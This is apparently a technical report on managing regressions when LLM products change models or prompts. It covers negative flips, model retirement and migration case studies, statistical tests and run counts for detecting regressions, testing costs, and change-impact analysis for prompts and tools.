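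"MUSCLE: A Model Update Strategy for Compatible LLM Evolution" describes a way to reduce negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. It adds a small set of extra weights, called a compatibility adapter, to the new model. For each token, training moves the adapted model's predictions towards the new model's if the adapted model already predicts the right token, and otherwise towards the old model's, which might have been right. This cut negative flips by up to 40% in an upgrade from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

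Much of the more recent work on the problem isn't about chatbots. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures the negative flips that occur when a product replaces its retriever, the part that finds relevant documents. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with negative flips in image classifiers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits the negative flip rate while teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer.

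Training methods like these require access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a hosted model can't use them. A company that runs its own models could also keep the old one and send it the inputs that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried a simple version of this, but no single signal predicted the flips well for every task and model. Their signals need data from inside the models, which closed hosted models don't expose.

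### Retirement dates

Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company retires old models because keeping them available is costly and complex. Anthropic preserves the weights, but customers can no longer use the models in the ordinary way.

OpenAI normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialized variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks. On 11 June 2026 it announced that GPT-5 would shut down on 11 December, and it recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. But its list gives only three months' notice for several dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with no explanation. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, after which requests return an error. Cloud companies that resell the models may have different dates.

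Both companies advise customers to test the replacement before the deadline. OpenAI suggests running representative requests on both models and comparing the outputs, speed and cost. Customers can run both only while the old model still works, so it makes sense to save its outputs on the whole test suite before it is shut down. Some customers also had to move their tests, because OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tool to shut down on 30 November 2026.

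Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for commits (saved code changes) that replaced a retired model or interface from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Of the matching commits, 3,933 concerned a model or interface that had already been shut down. Kim estimated that 82% of the migrations came after the shutdown date, after correcting for false matches using a sample of 300 that two people checked by hand.

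Kim's abstract equates late migration with migrating after the application had started failing, which goes too far. Among the late migrations in the hand-checked sample, 40% were repairs to something broken, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% were cleanup. If those shares hold generally, clear repairs made up about a third of all migrations. Some applications may not have been in use when the model shut down, and some developers may have fixed a failure without describing it.

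Longer notice seems to help. With 62 days' notice, 97% of migrations from Claude 3.5 Haiku came after shutdown, compared with 14% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. Kim estimates that making the notice about 2.7 times as long cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three-quarters. The exact effect is uncertain because the Assistants API was a whole programming interface, and having to rewrite code to leave it might encourage people to start early anyway. Also, 97% of migrations from a preview of GPT-4 with vision were late, despite 183 days' notice.

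Few of these developers seem to have measured how the new model affected their product. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mention an evaluation or regression suite, and 11% of the commits add a line of evaluation code or an automatic check. In 93% of the migrations, the developers changed the model's name without adding or using a software layer for switching between models. Some may have tested without recording it, and many of the projects are probably too small for anyone to expect a test suite.

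About 8% of the migrations involved silent failures, in which the application hid the error and kept running. One dog breed app identified every user's dog as a golden retriever, but it would have passed a check that the service was still responding.

### Verint's migration

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had a more thorough process. One of its services answers questions from a company's documents, mostly for call-center staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions. It ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how they replaced it:

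1. They began with eleven models that met Verint's rules on cost, privacy, bias and licensing.
2. They dropped models that couldn't reliably produce the XML format that the service needs. This removed both of OpenAI's open-weight models. Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, but adding examples to its prompt fixed it.
3. They ran the remaining models on an internal set of customer-service questions and on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test. They counted how often each model said it couldn't answer, and compared its correctness with Claude 3 Haiku's.
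4. They removed three models that they couldn't confidently say were more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was too slow.
5. They searched the answers for unwanted phrases such as "according to" and checked their formatting and length. Qwen3-32B did worse on style with its reasoning mode on, so they dropped that version.
6. They chose the models that covered every region and feature at the best price. Qwen3-32B without reasoning became the main model, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite took the work that involves files.

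Their written rule for step 4 was to remove models with a measurable loss of correctness, but they applied a stricter one. For instance, they removed Nova Lite even though it scored slightly above Claude 3 Haiku on both sets, because the true difference could have been zero or negative. With a small test set, such a rule may reject a good replacement.

### Correcting an imperfect judge

Grading every answer by hand would have taken too long, so Casey and colleagues used an LLM judge, which compared each answer with the source documents. Three people graded a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, to learn how often it was wrong. They disagreed about whether leaving out a useful detail made an answer wrong, and had to agree on rules as they went.

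On the internal questions, the graders found 40 right answers and 14 wrong ones. The judge accepted 37 of the 40, but also five of the 14. After a standard adjustment for the small sample, Casey and colleagues estimated that it accepts 90.5% of right answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. They then used Bayes' theorem to work out how much to trust each verdict:

chance that an accepted answer is right = 0.905 ÷ (0.905 + 0.375) = 71%

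chance that a rejected answer is right = 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.625) = 13%

The judge accepted 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers. Assuming that 71% of accepted answers and 13% of rejected ones were right gives a corrected score of about 60%. Because 54 hand-graded answers are too few to estimate the judge's error rates precisely, repeating the calculation with many plausible rates gave a range for the difference between two models. On the internal questions, Qwen3-32B scored 9.8 points higher than Claude 3 Haiku, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 16.2.

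The hand grading also helped in choosing a judge. On the internal questions, a correctness measure from RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, accepted about 76% of the right answers and 69% of the wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

The corrected scores are better for ranking models than as measures of accuracy. The formulas assume that an answer is as likely to be wrong as right before the judge grades it, but 74% of the hand-graded internal answers were right. This pulls every score towards 50% and probably makes the differences between models look smaller than they are. The method also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, which might not be true if the judge gives higher scores to a certain style of writing. Casey and colleagues compared averages, so they don't report how many questions Claude 3 Haiku had answered correctly and its replacement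 got wrong.

### Whether to rewrite the prompt

Verint had developed its prompt for Claude 3 Haiku, so the team tried adapting it to the new models. For Nova 2 Lite, they rewrote it by hand following Amazon's advice. They also used Amazon's automatic optimizer and another optimizer, which searches for better prompts by scoring them on examples.

None of the new prompts was clearly better on both test sets. The search-based optimizer's best prompt raised correctness on the internal questions by 8.0 points, but the share of questions the model declined rose from 2.1% to 7.5%, so it made fewer mistakes partly by answering fewer questions. The gain disappeared on HotpotQA, where the prompt from Amazon's optimizer did slightly worse than the original. Putting key instructions in capital letters gave small gains on both sets, but these could easily have been due to chance.

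Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries, built its product on GPT-4-32k. When OpenAI retired that model, Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview and later to GPT-4.1. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the old prompts passed 100% of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1.

The old prompts had relied on the model to infer what people meant. When asked for a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 often left out the instruction to sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that Tursio's code couldn't parse. After the team rewrote short prompts as long lists of explicit rules and examples, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

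They also built a set of 110 questions for future migrations, drawn from customers' workloads and sorted by difficulty. The hard ones include questions that had failed in earlier model changes. They run these on the new model, rewrite the prompts behind any failures using the provider's prompting guide, and repeat until everything passes. Then they run the ordinary regression suite, and if something fails, they add to the 110 questions and start again. Their first migration took a couple of months, and they say this process takes a couple of weeks.

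Tursio's team had tuned the old prompts until they passed every test on GPT-4-32k, so a new model could only match that score or fall below it. Rewriting prompts until the same tests pass can also fit them too closely to those tests. A fairer check would use questions that nobody had looked at while rewriting, but Tripathi and colleagues don't report one, or say how many times they ran each test.

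The two companies may have had different results because their products have different requirements. Tursio's product generates database queries, which have to be exact, and a missing sorting instruction gives the user the wrong result. Tursio could also trace each failure to a particular prompt and fix it. Verint's service writes prose, which can be right in many wordings, and its team was looking for a general improvement in a prompt that already worked. It therefore seems sensible to test the old prompt on the new model first, and rewrite it only where specific scenarios fail.

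## How many test runs does it take to detect a regression, and what do they cost?

Suppose the shop runs its 500 scenarios once before a change and once after, and the score falls by two points. The drop could easily be random variation.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested agents that do much the same work as the support assistant. The agents handle 555 business tasks, in areas such as customer support, retail and payments, by talking to a simulated user and calling tools that change records. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 464 tasks in the first round and 480 in each of the next two. If the shop had installed an update after the first round, it might have credited the update with the 2.9-point gain. The last two rounds had the same total, but 15 tasks that passed in the second round failed in the third, and another 15 did the reverse.

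The largest study of this kind is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check each fix. The study tested 12 combinations of three models, two versions of the surrounding code and two temperature settings. Each combination ran through the full set ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Even at temperature zero, one combination's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

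In one example at temperature zero, two runs wrote the same first 93 tokens. One then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. The other wrote "Let me check", searched a whole directory and solved the problem. These models solved between 16% and 64% of the tasks on average. A support assistant that passes 90% of its scenarios would probably vary less between runs, because a scenario that nearly always passes gives the same result in most runs.

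### False alarms, power and the smallest drop worth detecting

Before choosing a number of runs, the shop has to settle three things:

- The **false alarm rate** is the chance that the test reports a regression when the change made nothing worse.
- **Power** is the chance that the test reports a regression when there really is one of a given size.
- The **smallest drop worth detecting** is a business decision about how much worse the assistant could get before the shop would want to hold back the release.

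Suppose the old version passes 90% of runs, and the shop wants a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power. It uses a one-sided test, which looks only for drops. If it has to estimate the pass rates of both versions, the usual approximation is:

runs per version = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [old rate × (1 − old rate) + new rate × (1 − new rate)] ÷ drop²

Detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80% takes about 214 runs of each version, given a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a fall of that size. The calculation is (1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, where 1.645 and 1.28 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 90%.

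If the shop treats the old rate as known, perhaps because it has months of results, only the new version adds uncertainty:

runs of the new version = [(1.645 × √0.09 + 1.282 × √0.16) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 100

| Pass rate falls from 90% to | Runs of the new version, old rate known | Runs of each version, both rates estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 100 | about 214 |
| 85% | about 360 | about 745 |
| 88% | about 2,070 | about 4,200 |

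Detecting a drop one-fifth as large takes about 20 times as many runs. The shop's 500 scenarios, run once on each version, are more than enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80% but far too few to detect a fall to 88%. Treating the old rate as exact can also be a mistake, because a rate of 90% from 500 runs has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.3 points, which is large compared with a two-point drop.

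Bjarnason and colleagues reached similar numbers from their measurements. At a typical level of variation, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of all 500 tasks, or 4,500 task runs, per agent. Detecting a one-point difference takes 36 runs of all the tasks per agent. They assumed 80% power, which is less demanding.

### Comparing the same scenarios

The formulas above don't account for both versions being tested on the same scenarios. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test (1947), which does. It uses only the scenarios where the result flipped between versions. If the change made no overall difference, a flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain.

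Suppose the shop finds 30 negative flips and 20 gains. Its score falls from 450 passes to 440, a net loss of two percentage points. If losses and gains were equally likely, the chance of at least 30 losses in 50 flips would be about 0.10. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction gives an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.20. Neither is below 0.05, so the shop can't rule out chance. With 50 flips, it would need at least 32 losses to meet its one-sided 5% standard.

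The same two-point drop could be convincing if there were fewer flips. With 12 losses and two gains, the one-sided p-value would be 0.006. The number of scenarios therefore depends on how often results flip:

scenarios needed ≈ 8.56 × (share of scenarios that flip) ÷ drop²

To detect a two-point drop, the shop needs about 2,140 scenarios if 10% of them flip, as in the first example, and about 600 if 2.8% flip, as in the second. Both are well below the 4,200 runs per version in the table. But with 500 scenarios and 10% flipping, the shop has only about a 40% chance of detecting that drop.

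In *LLM regression testing*, Arnob (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the same 150 math problems, and its scores ranged from 81.3% to 86.0%. Ten of the 45 possible pairs of runs differed by at least three points, so a rule that treated a gap that large as a real change would have been wrong for 22% of pairs. A paired test on the individual problems found no significant difference between any two runs.

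With enough questions, a paired test can detect small losses. Kübler and colleagues ran 25,282 questions on versions of the same model compressed to run more cheaply. One version lost 0.79 points, with a p-value of 0.00002, and flipped 9.0% of the answers. Another flipped 8.7% but had almost exactly the original score. Even an identical rerun flipped 1.3%. A rule based on the number of flips would have treated the two compressed versions alike, although only one was worse.

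### Showing that any loss is small

The shop's result doesn't show that its update is safe, because a test that is too small can miss a drop. A shop that tested only ten scenarios would hardly ever find a significant drop.

*Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes a noninferiority test, which reverses the burden of proof. The shop first chooses a margin, the smallest loss it considers unacceptable. The test assumes the loss is at least that large, and the update passes only if the results contradict this assumption.

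In the example with 30 losses and 20 gains, the shop's best estimate is a loss of two points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. It can be 95% confident that the true loss is below 2 + 1.645 × 1.4, or 4.3 points. The update would pass with a five-point margin and fail with a three-point one. With a three-point margin, an update that makes no difference needs about 950 scenarios to have a 90% chance of passing, assuming 10% of them flip. An update slightly worse than the old version needs more.

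The margin should depend on the kind of failure. The shop might accept a three-point drop in friendly greetings but not in correctly handled refunds. Rare failures are especially hard to rule out. Even if the assistant issues no wrongful refunds in 500 independent runs, the true rate of wrongful refunds could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence.

Chen and Li (2026) use a stricter rule in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, accepting an update only if a paired test shows that it is better than the old version. This makes sense for an optional change meant to improve the product, but it would be a poor rule for a security fix or a forced move from a model that is being retired, where being about as good is enough.

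### Testing many slices

Suppose the shop divides its 500 scenarios into 20 slices of 25 and tests each slice at a 5% false alarm rate. If nothing has changed and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

A standard remedy is Holm's correction. The shop sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be at most 5% ÷ 20, or 0.25%, the next at most 5% ÷ 19, and so on until one exceeds its limit. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes regressions in small slices much harder to detect. In a slice with no gains, five losses would be significant without the correction, but with it the slice with the smallest p-value would need nine, more than a third of its scenarios.

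Pooling all the slices into one test gives more power to detect a change that does a little damage everywhere, but it can miss damage in one place. Kübler and colleagues also used a "max drop" test, which checks whether the largest drop among several benchmarks is larger than chance would explain. For one compressed model that lost only 0.11 points overall, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21. The max drop test gave 0.014, which suggests a real loss on at least one benchmark.

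It seems best to choose a few slices in advance, such as refunds, and give them more scenarios. If any other slice drops, the shop can rerun that slice on both versions. If the first drop was a fluke, a fresh comparison has about a 5% chance of showing another drop.

### Repeating scenarios or adding new ones

Running a scenario more times helps show whether that particular scenario has regressed, as in Xu and Wu's study of the GPT upgrades. Cacioli found that single runs missed 179 of the 425 questions whose results had reliably changed between Llama 3 and 3.1. Some of those misses may be due to temperature, which was zero for the single runs and 0.7 for the repeated ones.

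But repeating tests doesn't make up for missing scenarios, as Claude Code's caching bug showed. Suppose an update breaks the assistant on 2% of the kinds of request that customers make, and the shop can do 500 test runs. If it picks ten kinds at random and runs each 50 times, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten is affected. If it runs 500 different kinds once each, about ten should be affected.

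In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a single task, improving a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They ran each combination of agent and model 52 times. When they compared two combinations using three runs of each, the worse one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

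They also replaced the model with a larger one from the same family. The smaller model did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs, but over all the runs the larger model was clearly better on flights from 2006. On flights from 2007, its advantage was only 0.44 standard deviations of the variation between runs, down from nearly one. Repeating the runs had given a precise estimate of the improvement, but only for flights from 2006.

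With a fixed budget, the shop should usually add different scenarios before repeating any. Repeated runs are worth paying for when a scenario's results often vary or when a rare failure would be serious.

### Stopping early

If a new version fails almost everything, the shop doesn't need to finish the test. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score and stops once the evidence is strong enough. To distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, with the same error rates as before, it works as follows:

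1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each pass subtracts 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9 ÷ 0.8.
3. Each failure adds 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2 ÷ 0.1.
4. The version passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it reaches 2.89.

The test passes a version that has no failures in 20 runs and rejects one that fails its first five. On average it takes roughly 54 runs if the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, about half the 100 runs of the fixed test. If the rate is near 85%, it takes about 80.

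The test's stopping limits account for checking the score after every run. An ordinary test doesn't account for this, so a team that keeps checking its p-value and stops the first time it falls below 0.05 will get too many false alarms. The savings are smaller when the two versions perform similarly. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of cheaper evaluation methods, warns that such comparisons may need almost the full benchmark. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that a repeat of the same test may stop at a different point, which makes results harder to reproduce.

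Chen and Li avoid both problems by fixing the full test in advance and stopping early only when the remaining results could not change the verdict. In experiments with updates to two small models, their method skipped up to 71.4% of the planned runs when the update had made the model worse.

They also reuse the old version's stored results, so 256 new runs provide 256 paired comparisons instead of 128. The drawback is the winner's curse. A team often keeps the version that scored highest on its tests, and part of that score is probably luck, so the new version looks worse by comparison. Chen and Li call this bias protective because it makes a bad update harder to accept under their rule. But in a test for regressions, the same bias would cause false alarms, so the shop should rerun the old version before blaming the update.

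### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) combines several of these methods in an open-source tool for testing agents. To check an agent against a minimum pass rate, the tool calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the minimum pass rate is 85% and the agent passes 45 of 50 runs. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the lower end rises just above 85% and the agent passes. Allowing an inconclusive result is better than calling every result a pass or a fail, because the team can see when it needs more evidence.

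The rule for comparing two versions gives a fail only if the observed drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest drop worth detecting. If the true drop is exactly that size, the observed drop will be smaller about half the time by chance. A test designed for 90% power would therefore give a fail in only about 50% of cases, an inconclusive result in 40% and a pass in 10%. Bhardwaj, however, states that the rule would give a fail at least 90% of the time. The tool sends inconclusive results to a person for review, so the harm from this flaw depends on what that person does.

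AgentAssay also uses Wald's test to stop early, and turns each trace into a "behavioral fingerprint", a list of 14 numbers describing things like which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was and what the run cost. Hotelling's T², a statistical test, then compares the average fingerprints of two versions. A pass or fail result discards most of this information, so fingerprints could reveal a change in fewer runs. But the change isn't necessarily a regression, since the fingerprint also changes if the support assistant starts giving shorter, equally correct answers.

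Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials on five models in three settings: online shopping, customer support and writing code. In the main comparison, Wald's test used 22 trials, 78% fewer than the 100 used by the fixed test. The tool reported changes in 86% of cases when it used fingerprints, and in none when it used only pass or fail results.

These results are weak evidence about detecting regressions. The agents passed every trial in the comparison, so the pass rate had no drop to detect. Wald's test always stopped at 22 trials because the agents never failed, and an agent with occasional failures would have needed more trials. Bhardwaj says that experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are still in preparation. Without a known change to find, we can't tell how many of the 86% were useful detections and how many were false alarms. The paper also gives this figure as 79% elsewhere.

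Bhardwaj estimates that an ordinary regression check costs $25,000 to $75,000, based on 50 scenarios, 100 runs of each and a price of $5 to $15 per run. But the paper's own trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, and at that price the same 5,000 runs would cost about $150. At 15 cents a run, the price the paper gives for a customer support agent, they would cost $750. The higher estimate may be realistic for agents that work for hours, but not for a typical support assistant. It also includes enough runs to detect a ten-point drop in each scenario separately, and detecting a drop in the overall pass rate would take far fewer.

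The most striking claim is a 100% saving from using recorded traces instead of new runs. Recorded traces can show whether the old version broke a rule or which tools the tests have covered, but they can't show how a new model will act, because they contain the old model's choices. If the new model asks a customer for an order number where the old one issued a refund, the recording has no reply. Bhardwaj acknowledges this in a theorem that allows stored results for the old version but requires new runs of the changed one. Recorded traces can therefore save about half the runs in a regression test.

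### What the support assistant's tests would cost

The yearly cost of retesting is roughly:

yearly cost = releases × [versions × scenarios × repetitions × (price per run + grading per run) + results reviewed × price per review]

The number of versions to run is two if the shop reruns the old version, or one if it reuses stored results. Suppose the shop runs its 500 scenarios three times on both versions, for a total of 3,000 runs. An LLM judge costs two cents per run, and a person checks 100 results at $2 each (three minutes at $40 an hour). The shop releases 50 times a year.

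The tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* are a useful guide to the price per run. One pass through all 555 tasks cost between about $5 and $191, or 1 to 34 cents per task, depending on the model. These figures exclude the cost of the simulated user and the judge.

| Price per run | Runs and grading | Human review | One release | 50 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $90 | $200 | $290 | $14,500 |
| $0.10 | $360 | $200 | $560 | $28,000 |
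| $0.34 | $1,080 | $200 | $1,280 | $64,000 |

With the cheapest model, human review costs more than everything else combined. Using stored results would halve the figures in the second column, and running fewer scenarios after minor changes would save more.

Arnob calculated from his measurements that one run of 150 problems could reliably detect a change of 8.15 points, and five runs a change of 3.6. If the support assistant is about as variable as his model, this plan's 500 scenarios, run three times each, could detect a change of roughly 2.6 points on those same scenarios.

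Writing scenarios can cost more than running them. To reach the 2,140 scenarios in the earlier paired example, the shop would have to write 1,640 more, at a one-time cost of $16,400 ($10 each). Running all 2,140 once on both versions would cost about $514 at the middle price, including grading.

### Published costs

Other agent evaluations show how much the price per run depends on the task. *CFAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on construction companies' finances. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects costs from many benchmarks, including the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and PaperBench. HAL compares agents across nine benchmarks, and PaperBench has agents try to reproduce machine-learning research.

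| Source | What it covers | Total cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | 555 business tasks, once each | $5 to $191 | $0.01 to $0.34 |
| CFAgentBench | 40 finance tasks, five times each, at Claude prices | $12 to $57 | $0.06 to $0.29 |
| Hugging Face, on HAL | 21,730 runs with nine models | about $40,000 | about $1.84 |
| Hugging Face, on PaperBench | 20 research papers, once each | about $9,500 | about $475 |

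The HAL total covers many models, so it isn't the price of one retest. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800, but a single run of GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost up to $2,829. These figures are becoming dated, since *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used prices from September 2025 and models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

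Repetition multiplies all these costs. Hugging Face calculates that running HAL's whole comparison eight times would cost about $320,000. In PaperBench, grading costs $66 per paper with one judge and about $830 with another, so grading can cost more than the agent's $400 attempt.

The code around the model also affects the cost. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 through one coding agent and $1.86 through another. Most of the difference came from how much of the input the provider had already cached. A change to the shop's code could therefore raise the cost of both its product and its tests without changing any answers.

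Most of the cost of expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a product misbehave, is labor. Ten specialists working on the assistant for a 40-hour week at $100 an hour would cost $40,000, more than the shop's middle estimate for a year of automated retesting. The shop could hardly afford that for each of the 50 releases, but it might pay for a smaller exercise before a major change, when the automated scenarios are most likely to miss a new kind of failure.

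## Which behaviours can a change to a prompt or tool affect?

Many changes alter only a small part of a product, so rerunning all 500 scenarios after each one may be wasteful. Programmers have the same problem with ordinary code. They solve it with change-impact analysis, in which they work out which behaviors a change could affect and rerun only the tests of those behaviors.

### Selecting tests in ordinary software

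Suppose the shop's refund function looks up an order, then refuses it if it is more than 30 days old, refunds half the price if the item has been opened, and otherwise refunds the full price. If a programmer edits only the branch for opened items, a test in which a customer returns an unopened kettle runs the same code as before, so it should give the same result.

*Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) calls a selection method safe if it picks every existing test that could expose a fault in the changed program. No general procedure can find exactly those tests, so a safe method picks every test that runs new or changed code, or that used to run code the programmer has deleted. This group is larger but easier to identify.

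Their paper of the following year, *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique*, gives an algorithm for this:

1. Before the change, run every test and record which branches of the program it takes.
2. Compare the old and new versions one statement at a time, from the beginning and along every branch.
3. Wherever the versions differ, select all the tests whose records pass through that point.

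On seven small programs, the algorithm selected 56% of the tests on average. On five modified versions of a much larger program, part of an online game, it selected 4.8% of 1,035 tests. The game program waits for a player's command and then calls the routine for that command, which is probably why so few tests reached the changed code.

Picking fewer tests than this can be risky. In one faulty version of a text-replacement program, 4,658 tests ran the changed code, but only three revealed the fault. A team that picked one of the 4,658 at random would almost certainly have missed the fault.

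Impact analysis also helps AI agents that write code. *TDAD* (2026) describes a tool that maps which tests depend on which code, so that an agent knows what to check before it submits a change. With the tool, the agent broke 1.82% of previously passing tests across 100 tasks, down from 6.08%. The method in *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) lists the code that depends on the changed part, then has a language model refine the list using the bug report. This may give a more useful list, but the selection is no longer safe if the model removes relevant code.

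### The conditions for safe selection

Rothermel and Harrold's guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The old program gave the right output on every test.
- The testers can identify obsolete tests, whose input or expected output is no longer valid after the change.
- Apart from the code, everything that could influence the output stays the same.

The support assistant doesn't fully meet any of these. The first matters least, since a scenario that was already failing can't have regressed. The second takes some human judgment. If the shop extends its refund period to 60 days, someone has to notice that the expected result for the scenario with the 31-day-old order is now wrong.

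The third assumption is the hardest to meet, because the model's output is partly random and the provider may change the model without notice. A weaker version is more realistic for an AI product. It assumes that a scenario the change can't affect keeps the same chance of passing, although individual runs may differ. This still requires the shop to keep the model, its settings and the test data fixed. Rothermel and Harrold knew that randomness, timing and outside systems were a problem even for ordinary programs, and suggested looking for ways to control them in tests.

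Even when all the assumptions hold, a safe method only selects scenarios from the existing suite, so it can't find a fault that none of them would reveal.

### Why a prompt edit selects the whole suite

The system prompt is part of the model's input in every scenario. Editing it is like editing the first line of a program, a change for which Rothermel and Harrold's algorithm selects every test. A safe method therefore selects all 500 scenarios after any prompt edit and saves no test runs.

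After a change to code, programmers can sometimes rerun only some of the tests. If they change how a program declares a variable, for example, they only need to rerun the tests that reach a statement using that variable. Testers can't narrow the tests this way after changing a prompt, because the model processes the whole prompt together and leaves no reliable record of which instruction influenced which reply. An instruction to be brief could affect the content of a reply as well as its style, for example by causing the assistant to leave out the time limit for refunds.

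Prompt edits can also have effects that pass rates don't show. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that added an instruction discouraging coding agents from writing tests. With one model, token use fell by as much as 49%, while solved tasks fell only from 317 to 304 out of 500. Each version attempted each task only once, so the small drop could be chance. A team making a similar edit would want to compare costs and tool calls as well as results.

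Muse and colleagues try to predict which slices a prompt or model change has damaged. Their method runs a few scenarios from each slice on the changed product, compares the traces with the old version's, and ranks the slices by how likely they are to have regressed. The ranking was better than a random one, but it requires new runs from every slice, so the method doesn't predict the impact from the edit alone.

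### "Changing anything changes everything"

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) calls this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper describes systems at Google that make predictions from many inputs. Changing one input may change the importance of all the others, and changing the training settings or the choice of data may have the same effect. Even correcting an input that has always been slightly wrong can make predictions worse, because the model has probably learned to compensate for the error.

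Taken literally, the maxim would require a full retest after every change, because it covers everything that could change. Usually much less actually changes. Xu and Wu found that results on most questions were practically equivalent even when a whole GPT model was replaced.

The maxim also fits the model better than the rest of the product. Any part of the model's input can affect any part of its output, but much of the support assistant is outside the model, and fixing the refund tool doesn't retrain anything. A change can affect a scenario only if it alters something the model receives in that scenario, or alters another component that runs there.

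Some changes take little computation to analyze. Suppose a shop with 500 test scenarios adds a page about gift cards to its retrieval index. It can repeat the searches for every scenario without calling the model and compare the passages they return with the earlier ones. If the passages differ in 30 scenarios, it needs to rerun only those. They might include scenarios that have nothing to do with gift cards, because the new page could push another passage out of the results.

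Developers can also design a product so that fewer changes affect every scenario. If the shop's code adds the refund instructions only when a customer mentions a return, editing those instructions can't affect other conversations. But the code may fail to recognize a return, so the shop has to test that too. Sculley and colleagues similarly suggested using separate models for problems that divide naturally.

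After its Claude Code incident, Anthropic added guidance that prompt changes meant for one model should apply only to that model.

### Removing one line at a time

The effect of a line in a prompt is hard to predict, so a team can remove the line, rerun the suite and see what changes, as Anthropic's engineers did with Claude Code. Testing every line of a ten-line prompt this way takes 11 versions, the full prompt and ten that each omit a different line. Running 500 scenarios once on each version takes 5,500 runs, which cost $660 at the middle price given earlier (ten cents per run plus two cents for grading).

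Testing a prompt by removing one line at a time misses the effect of lines that do the same job. Suppose one line forbids refunds after 30 days and another requires the assistant to follow the returns policy, which contains the same limit. The assistant passes 92% of its refund scenarios with both lines and about 92% with either one removed, so each line looks unnecessary. Removing both might lower the pass rate to 60%.

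Single removals are better at finding two lines that do harm only in combination, because removing either one raises the score. But both lines then look harmful, and a team that deletes both may lose something useful when deleting one would have been enough. In either case, it is best to remove one line and rerun the suite on the shorter prompt before considering the next.

A line may also look useless because no scenario tests what it is for. An instruction about customers who report an injury would have no measurable effect if none of the 500 scenarios includes such a customer. False alarms also add up across tests, as they do across slices. With ten independent tests at a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

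Testing every combination of ten lines would take 1,024 versions and cost about $61,000. Software testers use a cheaper method called a covering array, a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any small group of settings at least once. A tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards agency, gives an example with ten on/off settings. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, 13 tests can cover every combination of values for any three of those settings.

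For the shop, that would mean 13 versions of the prompt and 6,500 runs, for $780. However, many of the versions would leave out several lines at once, so they would be quite unlike the prompt the shop plans to use. A low score also wouldn't show which missing lines caused it. It is probably more useful to remove pairs of lines on the same subject.

### Changes to tools

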